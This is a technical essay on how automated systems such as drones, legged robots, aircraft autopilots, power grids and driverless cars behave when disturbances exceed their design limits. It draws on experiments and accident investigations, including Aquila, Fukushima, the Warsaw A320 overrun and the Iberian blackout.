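The formula gives a strong guarantee only if ε is very small. A drone that makes ten decisions per second takes 288,000 steps in eight hours. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is only 75 per cent. A guarantee of 99.99 per cent requires an ε of about 3.5 in ten billion. A proof cannot supply ε, and to confirm such a figure from observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need about 8.6 billion independent steps without a model error, or 27 years of flying. Knowledge of physics can replace some of that data. The true risk may also be much lower than the formula suggests, because a model error need not lead to an accident.

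They also reply that the most worrying scenarios of losing control over advanced AI assume systems that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This is a reasonable answer for dangers that depend on planning, although a guarantee needs a model that is accurate for everything that might happen, not just for the course a planner chooses. The answer helps little with gusts, because a gust can destroy a drone even if nobody predicted it.

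The most general reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct and useful in practice, because engineers can audit explicit assumptions and monitor them during operation. It answers the objection that proofs are worse than the alternatives, but a guarantee is still no stronger than its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the strength of a guarantee should reflect the reliability of the model.

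*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, adds to the earlier doubts about modelling. It says that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. It also notes that the traditional guarantees for control systems apply under nominal conditions, and calls for systems that can respond to events nobody specified in advance. Its example from computer vision shows that a bound can cover the wrong kind of disturbance as well as the wrong amount. Researchers often prove that an image classifier tolerates any sufficiently small change to the pixels, but outdoor cameras have to cope with rain and fog.

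*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of safety in robots controlled by foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. Decision safety covers choices such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, while action safety concerns physical limits. Hardware limits and disturbances that violate the designers' assumptions threaten action safety. Filters that correct unsafe commands need an accurate model of the robot's movements, which Kim and colleagues say is often unavailable in unstructured places. They still recommend such filters as a separate last layer, because a network trained to behave well provides no independent barrier against its own mistakes.

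*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a more optimistic programme. Its proposed agents would learn a predictive model from experience while building a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. They would also detect and correct departures from their specifications. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the simplified model's error, and estimating ε requires this kind of information. For the drone, such a model might detect within a second that the wind was rising faster than predicted. That would give the drone time to leave if the wind built up gradually, but not if it arrived at full strength.

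## Experiments with disturbances beyond the assumed limit

In 2017, Fisac and colleagues flew a drone with and without the ability to detect an unexpected wind and move away from it.

### The drone and the fan

The drone, a light quadrotor, followed a slow wave up and down while a learning algorithm adjusted its vertical controller. A safety controller could override the algorithm near the floor and the ceiling. The researchers had computed the drone's safe region from its height and vertical speed, assuming that unmodelled forces would never change its vertical acceleration by more than 2 metres per second squared. In calm air, the actual disturbances were well below this design bound. In an earlier flight with a similar method, an initially untrained controller let a drone drop from mid-air, and the safety controller used full thrust to stop the fall just above the floor.

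About 45 seconds into the new flight, the researchers switched on a fan that stood on the ground and pointed sideways and slightly upwards. The model did not include sideways motion, but the drone's other controllers had to work harder to keep it level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion like an extra force. The effect grew stronger as the drone came closer to the ground.

When the safety controller relied on its assumed disturbance bound throughout, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, and did so again when its planned path next led into the airflow. In the other version, a program compared the measured disturbances with the bound during the flight. It soon found a mismatch near the floor, the safety controller took over, and the drone avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight.

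A drone can hit the floor in this way even if its motors are strong enough, because a bound that is too narrow makes the safety controller brake too late. Suppose that full thrust can accelerate a drone upwards at 5 metres per second squared in still air. If the controller assumes that airflow can reduce this by at most 2, leaving at least 3, it calculates that the drone can stop from one metre per second within 17 centimetres. If the airflow takes away 3 instead, the drone needs 25 centimetres, so braking at 17 centimetres means it hits the floor at almost 0.6 metres per second. Fisac and colleagues did not report how close the real drone's motors came to their limit, but the second flight shows that the same hardware could stay safe.

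### Checking the model in flight

The check has four steps.

1. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, provides a bell curve for the disturbance at each height and speed. A measurement in one state also changes the estimate for similar states.
2. The bound for each state is normally the interval that contains 95 per cent of its bell curve. A Hamilton-Jacobi calculation turns these bounds into a safe region and a safety controller.
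3. During the flight, the computer infers the disturbance from the drone's motion and updates the bell curves.
4. It then calculates the probability λ that the disturbance in the present state lies within the old bound. If λ falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over until λ recovers.

For a bound of ±b and an updated bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s,

λ = Φ((b − m)/s) − Φ((−b − m)/s),

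where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For example, with b = 2 and s = 1.02, λ starts at 95 per cent when m is zero. If measurements move the mean to −1.5, λ falls to 69 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the safety controller would therefore intervene while the estimated disturbance was still inside the bound.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the safety controller's action maintains or increases the computed safety margin at that moment with probability at least λ. The probability may be higher, since a disturbance outside the bound can push in a harmless direction. The guarantee is only local. A stronger check would test whether the bound holds everywhere along some boundary between the drone and the hazard, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

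In another flight, they tested the check on a bound that the drone had learned itself. After 10 seconds of data, the computer replaced a cautious bound with one that was too narrow. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the new limits, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it from descending. A better bound, based on 20 seconds of data, then let it resume its path.

The fan experiment favoured this method because the airflow grew stronger towards the ground, so the drone met weak wind before strong wind and had calmer air above it. If the fan had filled the whole room with strong wind, the check would still have detected the mismatch, but the drone would have had no calmer air to retreat to. The theory also treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, so it does not strictly cover a fan switched on in mid-flight. Fisac and colleagues therefore describe the local check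 as a "best-effort approach" in such conditions.

After retreating, the drone needs a new safe region. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) presents a much faster way to calculate one. In simulations of drones in wind, an update took less than a second for a model with two variables, but an average of 207 seconds for one with ten. During the update, the drone stays in a smaller part of the old region where the old assumptions still hold. With the ten-variable model, those assumptions would have to hold there for about three and a half minutes.

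### Pulling on a four-legged robot

The fan exceeded a bound that researchers had used in a safety calculation. For robots that learn in simulation, the comparable bound is the *training limit*, the largest disturbance applied during training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, trained two controllers for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, one with a new method, also called MAGICS, and one with an older method. In the simulation, an opponent that was also learning pulled on the robot with up to 50 newtons. The two methods differed mainly in how the learning programs accounted for each other's responses.

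A person then pulled on the real robot from different angles. With the MAGICS controller, the robot withstood the whole 25-second test, including a peak force above 120 newtons. It failed with the older controller, although the force peaked below 120 newtons. The person could not repeat the pulls exactly, and one comparison does not give a failure rate. But the MAGICS result shows that a robot can survive a force more than twice its 50-newton training limit. That limit was a simulator setting and did not affect the motors or the floor.

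The *physical limit* depends on the motors, the legs and the grip of the feet. *SAC-Loco* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to it on the same model of robot. The researchers commanded the robot to walk at 2.5 metres per second and held it back with a rope and a force gauge. The largest pull it could exert while walking stably was about 103 newtons forwards and 102 backwards. They report about 74 and 98 newtons for an earlier controller, FACET. Since the result depends on the controller, 103 newtons is only a lower bound on what the hardware can do.

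A robot can also survive a pull that it cannot resist, by giving way. To stay upright, it has to move the centre of its supporting feet in the direction of the pull by about

v√(z/g) + Fz/(mg),

where v is its velocity in that direction, z the height of its body, m its mass, F the force and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a 15-kilogram robot at rest with its body 0.3 metres above the floor, this is 10 centimetres at 50 newtons, 24 at 120 and 61 at 300. How strong a pull the robot can survive therefore depends on how quickly it can step and how much free floor it has, as well as on its strength.

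SAC-Loco uses this approach. One learned controller makes the robot walk and yield to moderate forces, and another makes it step towards the required position as fast as possible. A third network estimates whether the robot can still recover and decides when to switch. Better decision logic also lets the same legs withstand more force. For example, the recovery controller turns the robot's head or tail towards the pull, because the robot can withstand more force along its body than across it.

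Zhang and colleagues trained SAC-Loco and two other controllers, HAC-Loco and FACET, with forces of up to 700 newtons along each horizontal axis, lasting between half a second and three seconds. A person then tried to topple the real robot with a rope. The researchers recorded five failures each for HAC-Loco and FACET, at average peak forces of 120 and 194 newtons respectively, and none for SAC-Loco.

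Both of the other controllers therefore failed far below their training limit, whereas the MAGICS controller survived far above its own. We can tell little about where a robot will fail from its training limit alone. Zhang and colleagues' simulations give failure rates, but their rope test does not, because they do not state how many pulls each controller received. An average over failures also leaves out the equally strong pulls that the robot survived.

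| Force in the simulation | SAC-Loco failures | HAC-Loco failures | FACET failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 N | 0% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 100–200 N | 0.2% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 200–300 N | 0.7% | 32.7% | 19.2% |
| 300–400 N | 3.4% | 56.4% | 27.8% |
| 400–500 N | 8.4% | 71.4% | 43.7% |
| 500–600 N | 15.9% | 81.8% | 64.1% |

In the last row, SAC-Loco achieves a risk of 15.9 per cent, so the lowest achievable risk for the simulated robot is at most that. HAC-Loco's risk is 82 per cent, of which at least 66 percentage points are excess risk that better decisions could remove.

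Some of SAC-Loco's failures come from missing information. The real robot has no force sensor, so its controllers infer the pull from the motion of its body and joints. During training, Zhang and colleagues used another version that received the exact force, velocity and height from the simulator. Between 300 and 600 newtons, this version failed 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for the version that runs on the robot. Nobody knows how much of that 6.2 per cent is due to weak legs and how much to imperfect control. Decision logic still matters at these forces, since the failure rate rose to 69 per cent when they trained the recovery controller without the stepping formula.

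### Hitting a humanoid

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, object to tests in which a person disturbs the robot with a rope, kick, hockey stick or yoga ball, because a person cannot deliver the same disturbance twice. They instead used a machine from injury research that drives a 6.4-kilogram ram forward with compressed air, at a speed they could set to within 0.1 metres per second.

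Researchers used a ram to hit the humanoid robot Digit from the front 36 times while it walked on the spot under three controllers. With the best controller, the robot withstood an impact with a momentum of 26.4 kilogram-metres per second, or a ram speed of about 4.1 metres per second. This is about the momentum reported for an Olympic boxer's straight punch. Harder impacts did not always have worse outcomes. The researchers could not control every detail of the robot's movement, such as which foot was in the air when the ram struck. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a robot that withstood one impact will withstand every weaker one.

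Disturbances can also come from errors in the robot's own model. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied input-to-state safety to the humanoid TOCABI. Their disturbance was the difference between the motion a simple model predicts and the motion the robot actually makes. The two differed partly because the robot's mass was 102 kilograms, while the model used 96. They did not push the robot or measure how much force would make it fall.

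In one experiment, a person steered the robot's hand towards a box by remote control while a safety filter corrected the commands. A smaller value of the filter's parameter ε means a stronger correction. With ε = 30, the filter prevented a collision in all four trials. With ε = 50, the spheres that represented the hand and the box overlapped in all three trials, by up to 8 centimetres. If ε made no difference, the chance that the three failures would all occur in the trials with ε = 50 would be 1 in 35. The robot's arm was the same in every trial, so these failures came from the choice of ε.

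Stronger corrections are not always safer. In a simulation with links 20 per cent heavier than the model assumed, Lee and colleagues also varied α, which sets how quickly the hand may approach the edge of the safe set. With ε = 10, no collisions occurred up to α = 30, but from α = 35 the commands jittered near the edge and collisions returned. The researchers also caution that the robot may still lose its balance if the ground's height or grip differs from what they assumed.

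### Drones in artificial wind

In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) flew a 50-gram drone through gates in fan-generated winds of up to 3.5 metres per second. A learned planner chose the drone's velocity, and one of two lower-level controllers turned that choice into motor commands. In 80 experiments, the average success rate was 94.6 per cent with one controller and 36.0 per cent with the other.

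The better controller compares the target acceleration with the measured acceleration and adds the difference to the previous thrust command, so it doesn't need to predict the wind. If the drone should hold a steady speed but is accelerating to the left, the controller adds thrust to the right, whatever the cause. The wind speeds were within the training range, which included jets of up to 10 metres per second. But the planner had trained with one gate and one fan, and the real course had up to six gates and four fans.

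*Direct Rotor Thrust Sensing and Feedback Control for Disturbance Rejection of Multirotors* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a test rig with two rotors. Crosswind tends to lift a drone's nose. In a crosswind of about 6 metres per second, a standard controller, which regulates rotor speed, increased the second rotor's thrust but overshot, and the rig tipped to its maximum deflection in the other direction. A controller that measured thrust directly kept the tilt within 10 degrees in the same wind. The rig reached the limit of its range of movement under the standard controller, but its motors clearly had enough power to cope with the wind.

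A high crash rate in strong wind can be misleading because the controller may be the cause. In the simulations of *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), one standard controller crashed a racing drone in every windy trial. Its settings came from a 27-gram drone, which has about a thirtieth of the racer's mass. Another standard controller, tuned for the racer, never crashed in the same wind. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) reports that a strong gust can trigger a "flyaway", a rapid uncontrolled climb, in a fault-free drone whose controller behaves badly in some flight conditions. Such a drone may crash while its motors still have plenty of power.

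### Wrong decisions or too little force?

The hardware tests differ in which limit the disturbance exceeded, if any.

| Test | Assumed limit | Actual disturbance | What exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone beside a fan | ±2 m/s² of vertical acceleration | Airflow missing from the model | Kind, and probably size |
| Quadruped with MAGICS | Pulls of 50 N | Peak above 120 N | Size |
| Quadruped with HAC-Loco or FACET | Pulls of 700 N per axis | Average peaks of 120 and 194 N at failure | Nothing measured |
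| Small drone among fans | Jets of 10 m/s from one fan | 3.5 m/s, up to four fans | Arrangement |

None of these tests systematically varied how long the disturbance lasted. Zhang and colleagues did so in simulation, using pulls of 0.25 to 3 seconds, and found that FACET failed more often when strong pulls lasted longer.

In every row, some controller did well on the same kind of hardware in similar conditions. This suggests that most of the failures came from the decision rule, although the rope tests could not match the pulls exactly. It also shows that better decisions can remove much of the risk even beyond an assumed limit.

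But these tests don't show that running out of control authority is a rare cause of failure. Researchers usually run them to compare controllers, and a gust that defeats every controller doesn't help with that, so they have good reason to choose disturbances that at least one controller can survive. To find the physical limit, they would have to increase the disturbance until even the best controllers failed, and record whether the motors were already at full power.

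### What a few trials cannot show

The number of trials severely limits what anyone can conclude from a success. If the true failure rate is ε (here a probability, not the filter setting), the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with confidence 1 − β, a tester therefore needs

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

trials, all of them successful. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, use this formula for legged robots. Ruling out a failure rate of 2 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 342 trials. By the same formula, the four successes with TOCABI rule out only failure rates above 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A single success, as in the MAGICS test, rules out only rates above 95 per cent.

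The formula also requires the trials to be a random sample of the conditions that matter. In one of their simulations, a robot survived 100 trials that combined a 40-newton push along its walking direction with a 25-newton push from the left. When the 25-newton push came from the right instead, the robot fell in five trials out of ten. A tester who had seen only the 100 successes would have had no reason to suspect this difference. The researchers found a likely reason for such differences in a two-legged robot that drifted less than 5 centimetres to one side in ten seconds of walking.

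In another simulation, a robot received commands that switched back and forth between a low and a high speed. It stayed upright when the switching was slow or fast, but fell at frequencies in between. Testing only the two extremes would have missed the problem.

Laboratory disturbances are also simpler than natural ones. A fan stays in one place, so a drone that has found the edge of its airflow can move out of it. A storm can cover the whole site and grow stronger during the retreat. Because researchers decide when to pull the rope, their tests cannot measure how often a working robot will meet such a force. In the simulations, SAC-Loco failed in 0.7 per cent of pulls between 200 and 300 newtons. At that rate, a robot would fall about seven times per million hours if it met such a pull once in a thousand hours, and about seven thousand times if it met one every hour.

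## Accident investigations

Operators cannot control the strength of the wind outside a laboratory. On 28 June 2016, Facebook first flew its full-size Aquila, a solar-powered drone designed to relay internet signals to remote places. It had a wingspan of more than 42 metres and weighed about 430 kilograms. The flight, over an army test range near Yuma, Arizona, went well for an hour and a half, until a wing broke six metres above the ground.

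### A gust on the glidepath

Aquila could land only under its autopilot. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the crew rehearsed a landing at 7:04 with the autopilot flying an approach well above the ground. The rehearsal went normally, but the crew noticed that the wind at the aircraft's altitude had risen above 7 knots, the intended limit for the test. At 7:37 they commanded the real landing. During the descent, the aircraft measured winds of 12 to 18 knots.

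About five seconds before the wing failed, a gust lifted the aircraft above its glidepath, the sloping line to the landing site. The autopilot lowered the nose to return to the glidepath, and the airspeed rose from the normal 24 knots to 28. As the aircraft came back down to the glidepath, the autopilot began to raise the elevons, the control surfaces on the wings. At that speed and with the nose low, the raised elevons pressed the outer wings down and twisted them until the right one broke.

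By the last gust, the motors were near idle and the autopilot had let the inboard propellers spin freely in the airflow, its highest-drag configuration. The NTSB attributed the accident to gusts "beyond the capabilities of the autopilot", listed the autopilot computer as "Capability exceeded", and named insufficient drag as a contributing factor.

Unlike the drone at the wall, the autopilot still had a choice. An aircraft above its glidepath has surplus energy, which it can lose through drag or convert into speed. If all of that energy becomes speed, a drop of only 2.8 metres takes the aircraft from 24 to 28 knots. With drag already at its maximum, the autopilot could return quickly to the glidepath or hold its speed, but no logic could have done both.

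Flying faster was more dangerous than staying too high. Aerodynamic loads grow with the square of the airspeed, so at the same angles they are 36 per cent higher at 28 knots than at 24. An aircraft that stays 2.8 metres too high only lands further on, by 56 metres on a slope of 1 in 20, for example. The landing area at Yuma was about 150 metres long.

Facebook seems to have reached a similar view. *Facebook Aquila 1A Drone Accident*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, lists Facebook's two proposals, an adjustable airbrake and new autopilot logic that favours airspeed over glidepath. Unlike the airbrake, the new logic would add no control authority, so it could help only if the autopilot had a safer option than the one it took. The command to lower the nose was therefore probably not correct in the sense used here, although the autopilot followed its design. Some doubt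 remains because the NTSB relied on Facebook's analysis of the flight data and did not report a simulation in which the aircraft held its speed through the same gusts.

A second Aquila, with spoilers to increase drag, landed successfully in May 2017. Facebook had also revised the landing procedure, so the flight does not show which change mattered.

The autopilot had no warning of the gust, but the crew could choose when to land and knew 33 minutes before they commanded the landing that the measured wind exceeded their own limit. Landing straight after the rehearsal would probably have been safer, since the NTSB classed the turbulence as convective, the kind that builds as the sun heats the ground. The investigators do not explain why the crew waited.

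### The right shutdown and the wrong wall

The most important automatic decision at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on Japan's Pacific coast, was correct. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the plant's systems detected the shaking and shut down the operating reactors. This stopped the chain reaction, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive products decay. An hour after shutdown, the heat is roughly 1.5 per cent of full power, or about 36 megawatts for a reactor that had been producing 2,400. Pumps have to remove this heat, and most of them need electricity.

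The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency diesel generators took over. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of them, and three reactor cores eventually melted. After 2002, the operator, TEPCO, had raised the tsunami height it expected at the site to 5.7 metres. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, the reported run-up was about 14 metres.

The IAEA's report on its mission to Japan that May, *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011), comes close to describing correct decisions with insufficient means. It concluded that the Fukushima Daiichi plant had too few independent layers of protection against tsunamis, although its designers had considered the hazard. It also concluded that the staff had managed the accident "in the best way possible" given the extreme circumstances.

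The flood left the staff with less information as well as less power. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, summarizing a later IAEA report, notes that operators lost their instruments and had little indication of the plant's condition. Correct decisions could therefore achieve far less after the flood than an hour earlier.

The IAEA reports that automatic systems also shut down the operating reactors at three other plants on the same coast, Onagawa, Tokai and Fukushima Daini, and that the tsunami reached those plants too. The automatic systems had made the same correct decision at Fukushima Daiichi, but these three plants avoided a meltdown because more of their power and cooling survived the water.

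No change to the shutdown logic would have saved Fukushima Daiichi. However, the objection that a system should avoid conditions it can't withstand does apply to decisions made in the years before the accident. TEPCO had already calculated that higher tsunamis were possible. According to a passage of a later IAEA report quoted by the International Business Times, the company took no interim measures in response, and the regulator did not require it to act promptly.

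### The touchdown rule at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, killing two of the 70 people on board. Its brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers worked and could have stopped it, but the aircraft's software delayed their activation.

Thomas (2018), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, explains that the software existed to prevent the thrust reversers from deploying in the air, so it had to decide whether the aircraft had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions:

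- The spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift, opened only if both main landing legs carried at least 6.3 tonnes each or the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots.
- The reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, required weight on both legs.
- The wheel brakes worked only once the wheels were turning fast enough.

The pilot had banked right against a crosswind. The right leg touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the nose leg followed three seconds later. The left leg did not register a landing until nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. Meanwhile, the tyres were sliding on a film of water, so the wheels did not spin up. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

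The high speed also kept weight off the wheels. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 152 knots the wings still carried 51.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. That left 7.3 tonnes on the landing gear, while the rule required 12.6 tonnes on the two main legs together. Even with the wings level, the software would have delayed braking by about four seconds.

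The tailwind also exceeded the manual's 10-knot limit. The flight recorder showed 18 knots at touchdown. Leyman modelled the landing and changed one condition at a time to see what would have prevented the overrun.

| Change | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind reduced to 10 knots | 2,955 m |
| No delay in braking | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed reduced to the manual's maximum | 2,700 m |
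| Tyres grip, so the wheels also spin up at once | about 2,350 m |

According to this model, removing the excess tailwind alone would not have kept the aircraft on the runway, but removing the software's delay would have stopped it with 55 metres to spare. That margin is only 2 per cent of the distance, and Leyman had to estimate some of the aircraft's properties. However, the model matches to within two metres the distance at which the real aircraft had slowed to 70 knots.

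Thomas stresses that the software "operated exactly as designed". That does not make its decision correct, because the aircraft already had the information for a better one. Leyman points to the later A330 and A340, whose rule is satisfied by one main leg plus the nose leg. At Warsaw, that rule would have released the spoilers and reversers about 500 metres earlier. According to Thomas, Airbus reduced the required load from 6.3 to 2 tons after the accident. However, a looser rule makes it easier for a false signal to deploy the reversers in flight.

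The Main Commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a further influence. The cockpit displays showed the tailwind, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. Leyman's figures partly support the commission. The software's rule worked within the manual's limits, though it left little margin beyond them. If the crew had kept airspeed and tailwind within those limits and landed with the wings level, the software would have recognised the landing at once, and the aircraft would have stopped after 2,225 metres.

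### Protection that spread a blackout

Unlike the Warsaw accident, in which one computer assessed a landing incorrectly, the blackout of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 resulted from the combined responses of thousands of automatic devices, each acting on its own measurements. More than 50 million people lost power, in some regions for up to 16 hours.

High voltage caused the blackout. Grid operators control voltage partly through *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the official investigation, explains that Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would therefore absorb only 10 when its output fell to 50, regardless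 of the voltage. In the minute before the collapse, about 500 megawatts of large renewable generation ramped down, and the voltage rose.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, shows the sequence:

- At 12:32:57, plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected.
- At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts followed.
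- Within two more seconds, another 928 megawatts had gone.
- At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped the next plants. Overvoltage protection triggered these disconnections, and some came too early because owners had set the threshold below the required level or left out the time delay that lets a brief spike pass. Other disconnections are harder to judge. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a voltage of 435.4 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid when the first of two substations near Badajoz tripped, but the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts and some plants had to stay connected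 only up to the same voltage. A plant that disconnected just above that limit made the right decision for its own equipment but increased the disturbance for every other plant.

The automatic emergency plans then disconnected customers, as designed. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Cutting demand is the right response to such a shortage, but it does not correct overvoltage and can make it worse, because lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage.

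Spain's grid still had unused equipment for controlling voltage. About 42 per cent of the capacity of its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, was disconnected at 12:32, partly because operators had switched some off when voltage was low a few minutes earlier. Operators switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to reconnect them. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that more inertia, the stored energy of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Automatic switching and plants that respond to voltage would have been more useful than extra inertia.

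The parties emphasize different causes. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that some plants had disconnected incorrectly and that others had broken the rules on voltage control. It described its own planning for the day as appropriate, on the assumption that every plant would meet its obligations. ENTSO-E's panel also found faults in the plants, but it listed the manual switching and the wide voltage range as causes too. The assumption that every plant will comply is also a design bound, and an operator can check it before an emergency.

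### Driverless cars in water and darkness

A much simpler case of a wrong decision involved Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of a Texas road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

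The car had enough information and its brakes were evidently working, so it could have stopped. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect as software that may let a car slow and then enter standing water on faster roads, and counts 3,791 affected systems. Waymo first responded by restricting driving, on the day of the incident, at times and in places with a higher risk of floods. The software remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The account of the car's behaviour comes from Waymo, but the company had little reason to invent a fault in its software.

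On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. The same company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

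In a statement quoted by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo attributes some of the delays to a backlog of these requests. Suppose the remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute. They can keep up with 40 a minute, but if 100 arrive each minute, 500 cars will be waiting after ten minutes. Asking for help is a sensible decision for one car at one dark intersection, but the system relied on few cars needing help at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

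### Comparing the cases

| Case | Assumed bound | Actual disturbance | Automation's decision | Authority left | Would better logic have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila | Wind of 7 knots | 12–18 knots, with gusts | Lower the nose to regain the glidepath | No more drag, but it could still hold its speed | Possibly |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Tsunami of 5.7 m | About 14 m | Shut down the reactors | Very little power for cooling | No |
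| Warsaw | Tailwind of 10 knots, weight on both legs | 18 knots, one leg first, sliding tyres | Hold back spoilers and reversers | Both in working order | Probably, by a small margin |
| Iberian grid | Mainly a shortage of generation | Rapid rise in voltage | Disconnect plants, then customers | 42% of shunt reactor capacity unused | Probably, with automatic voltage control |
| Waymo, flood | No depth stated | Water too deep to cross | Slow down and drive on | Working brakes | Yes |
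| Waymo, power cut | Few requests for help at once | Signals dark across much of the city | Stop and ask | Cars able to drive | For many of the stalled cars |

Only Fukushima Daiichi closely resembles the drone at the wall, because the automatic decision was correct but the plant lacked the physical means to prevent the harm. In the other cases, the machine or network could still have done something useful when things went wrong. The phrase "capability exceeded" in an accident report is therefore weak evidence that no controller could have coped. At Yuma, it was used for both a shortage of drag and a questionable choice between two goals.

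The last column is also the least certain, because investigators can read what happened from a flight recorder but need a model to work out what would have happened under different logic. Leyman and the Iberian panel made such calculations. For Aquila, the main evidence is that the operator thought new logic was worth proposing.

The official cause also does not establish how much of the risk came from decisions. Leyman quotes a US Air Force definition that counts anything as a cause if correcting it would have prevented the accident or reduced the damage. He argues that, by this definition, the crew, the aircraft's design and the conditions at the airfield could all be causes at Warsaw, and that singling one out is not worthwhile. By the same definition, the wind, the missing airbrake, the autopilot's priorities and the timing of the landing could all be causes at Yuma.

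### The exceedances nobody investigates

Six accidents and breakdowns can't show how often exceeding a design limit leads to harm, because harmless cases are rarely investigated. Suppose an operator has four accidents in 10,000 flights, two of them in wind above the limit. If only 100 flights met such wind, the risk was 2 per cent above the limit and 0.02 per cent below it, about a hundred times lower. If 5,000 flights did, the risk was 0.04 per cent on either side, and exceeding the limit made no difference. The accident files would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a count of the uneventful flights.

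The records contain some evidence of limits being exceeded without an accident. Aquila's rehearsal at 7:04 went normally in wind already above the limit, and the NTSB mentions it only because the aircraft broke 39 minutes later. At Warsaw, two aircraft that landed shortly before the Lufthansa flight reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, on the same approach. The commission does not give their tailwinds, so its report does not show whether they also exceeded the limit.

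Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco power cut, a rare count of successes. Dividing the 1,500 stalled cars by that number would not give a failure rate, because one figure counts crossings and the other counts cars, some of which may have been stuck behind others. A stalled car is also a much smaller harm than a collision. Still, the 7,000 crossings show that the ordinary rule for dark signals usually worked, despite the pictures of blocked streets.

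Reporting thresholds hide other exceedances. During the Iberian blackout, Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for 16 seconds. Under the European incident scale, a voltage violation counts only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). If the grid had recovered, those 16 seconds would not have been recorded as a voltage violation.

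Accident files also distort the comparison between software and hardware because they leave out successes. If a controller saves an aircraft from a gust, or a strong wing survives one despite a poor command, there is no accident to investigate. The files therefore contain the cases in which neither the logic nor the structure was good enough, and they are weak evidence of how many accidents each prevents.

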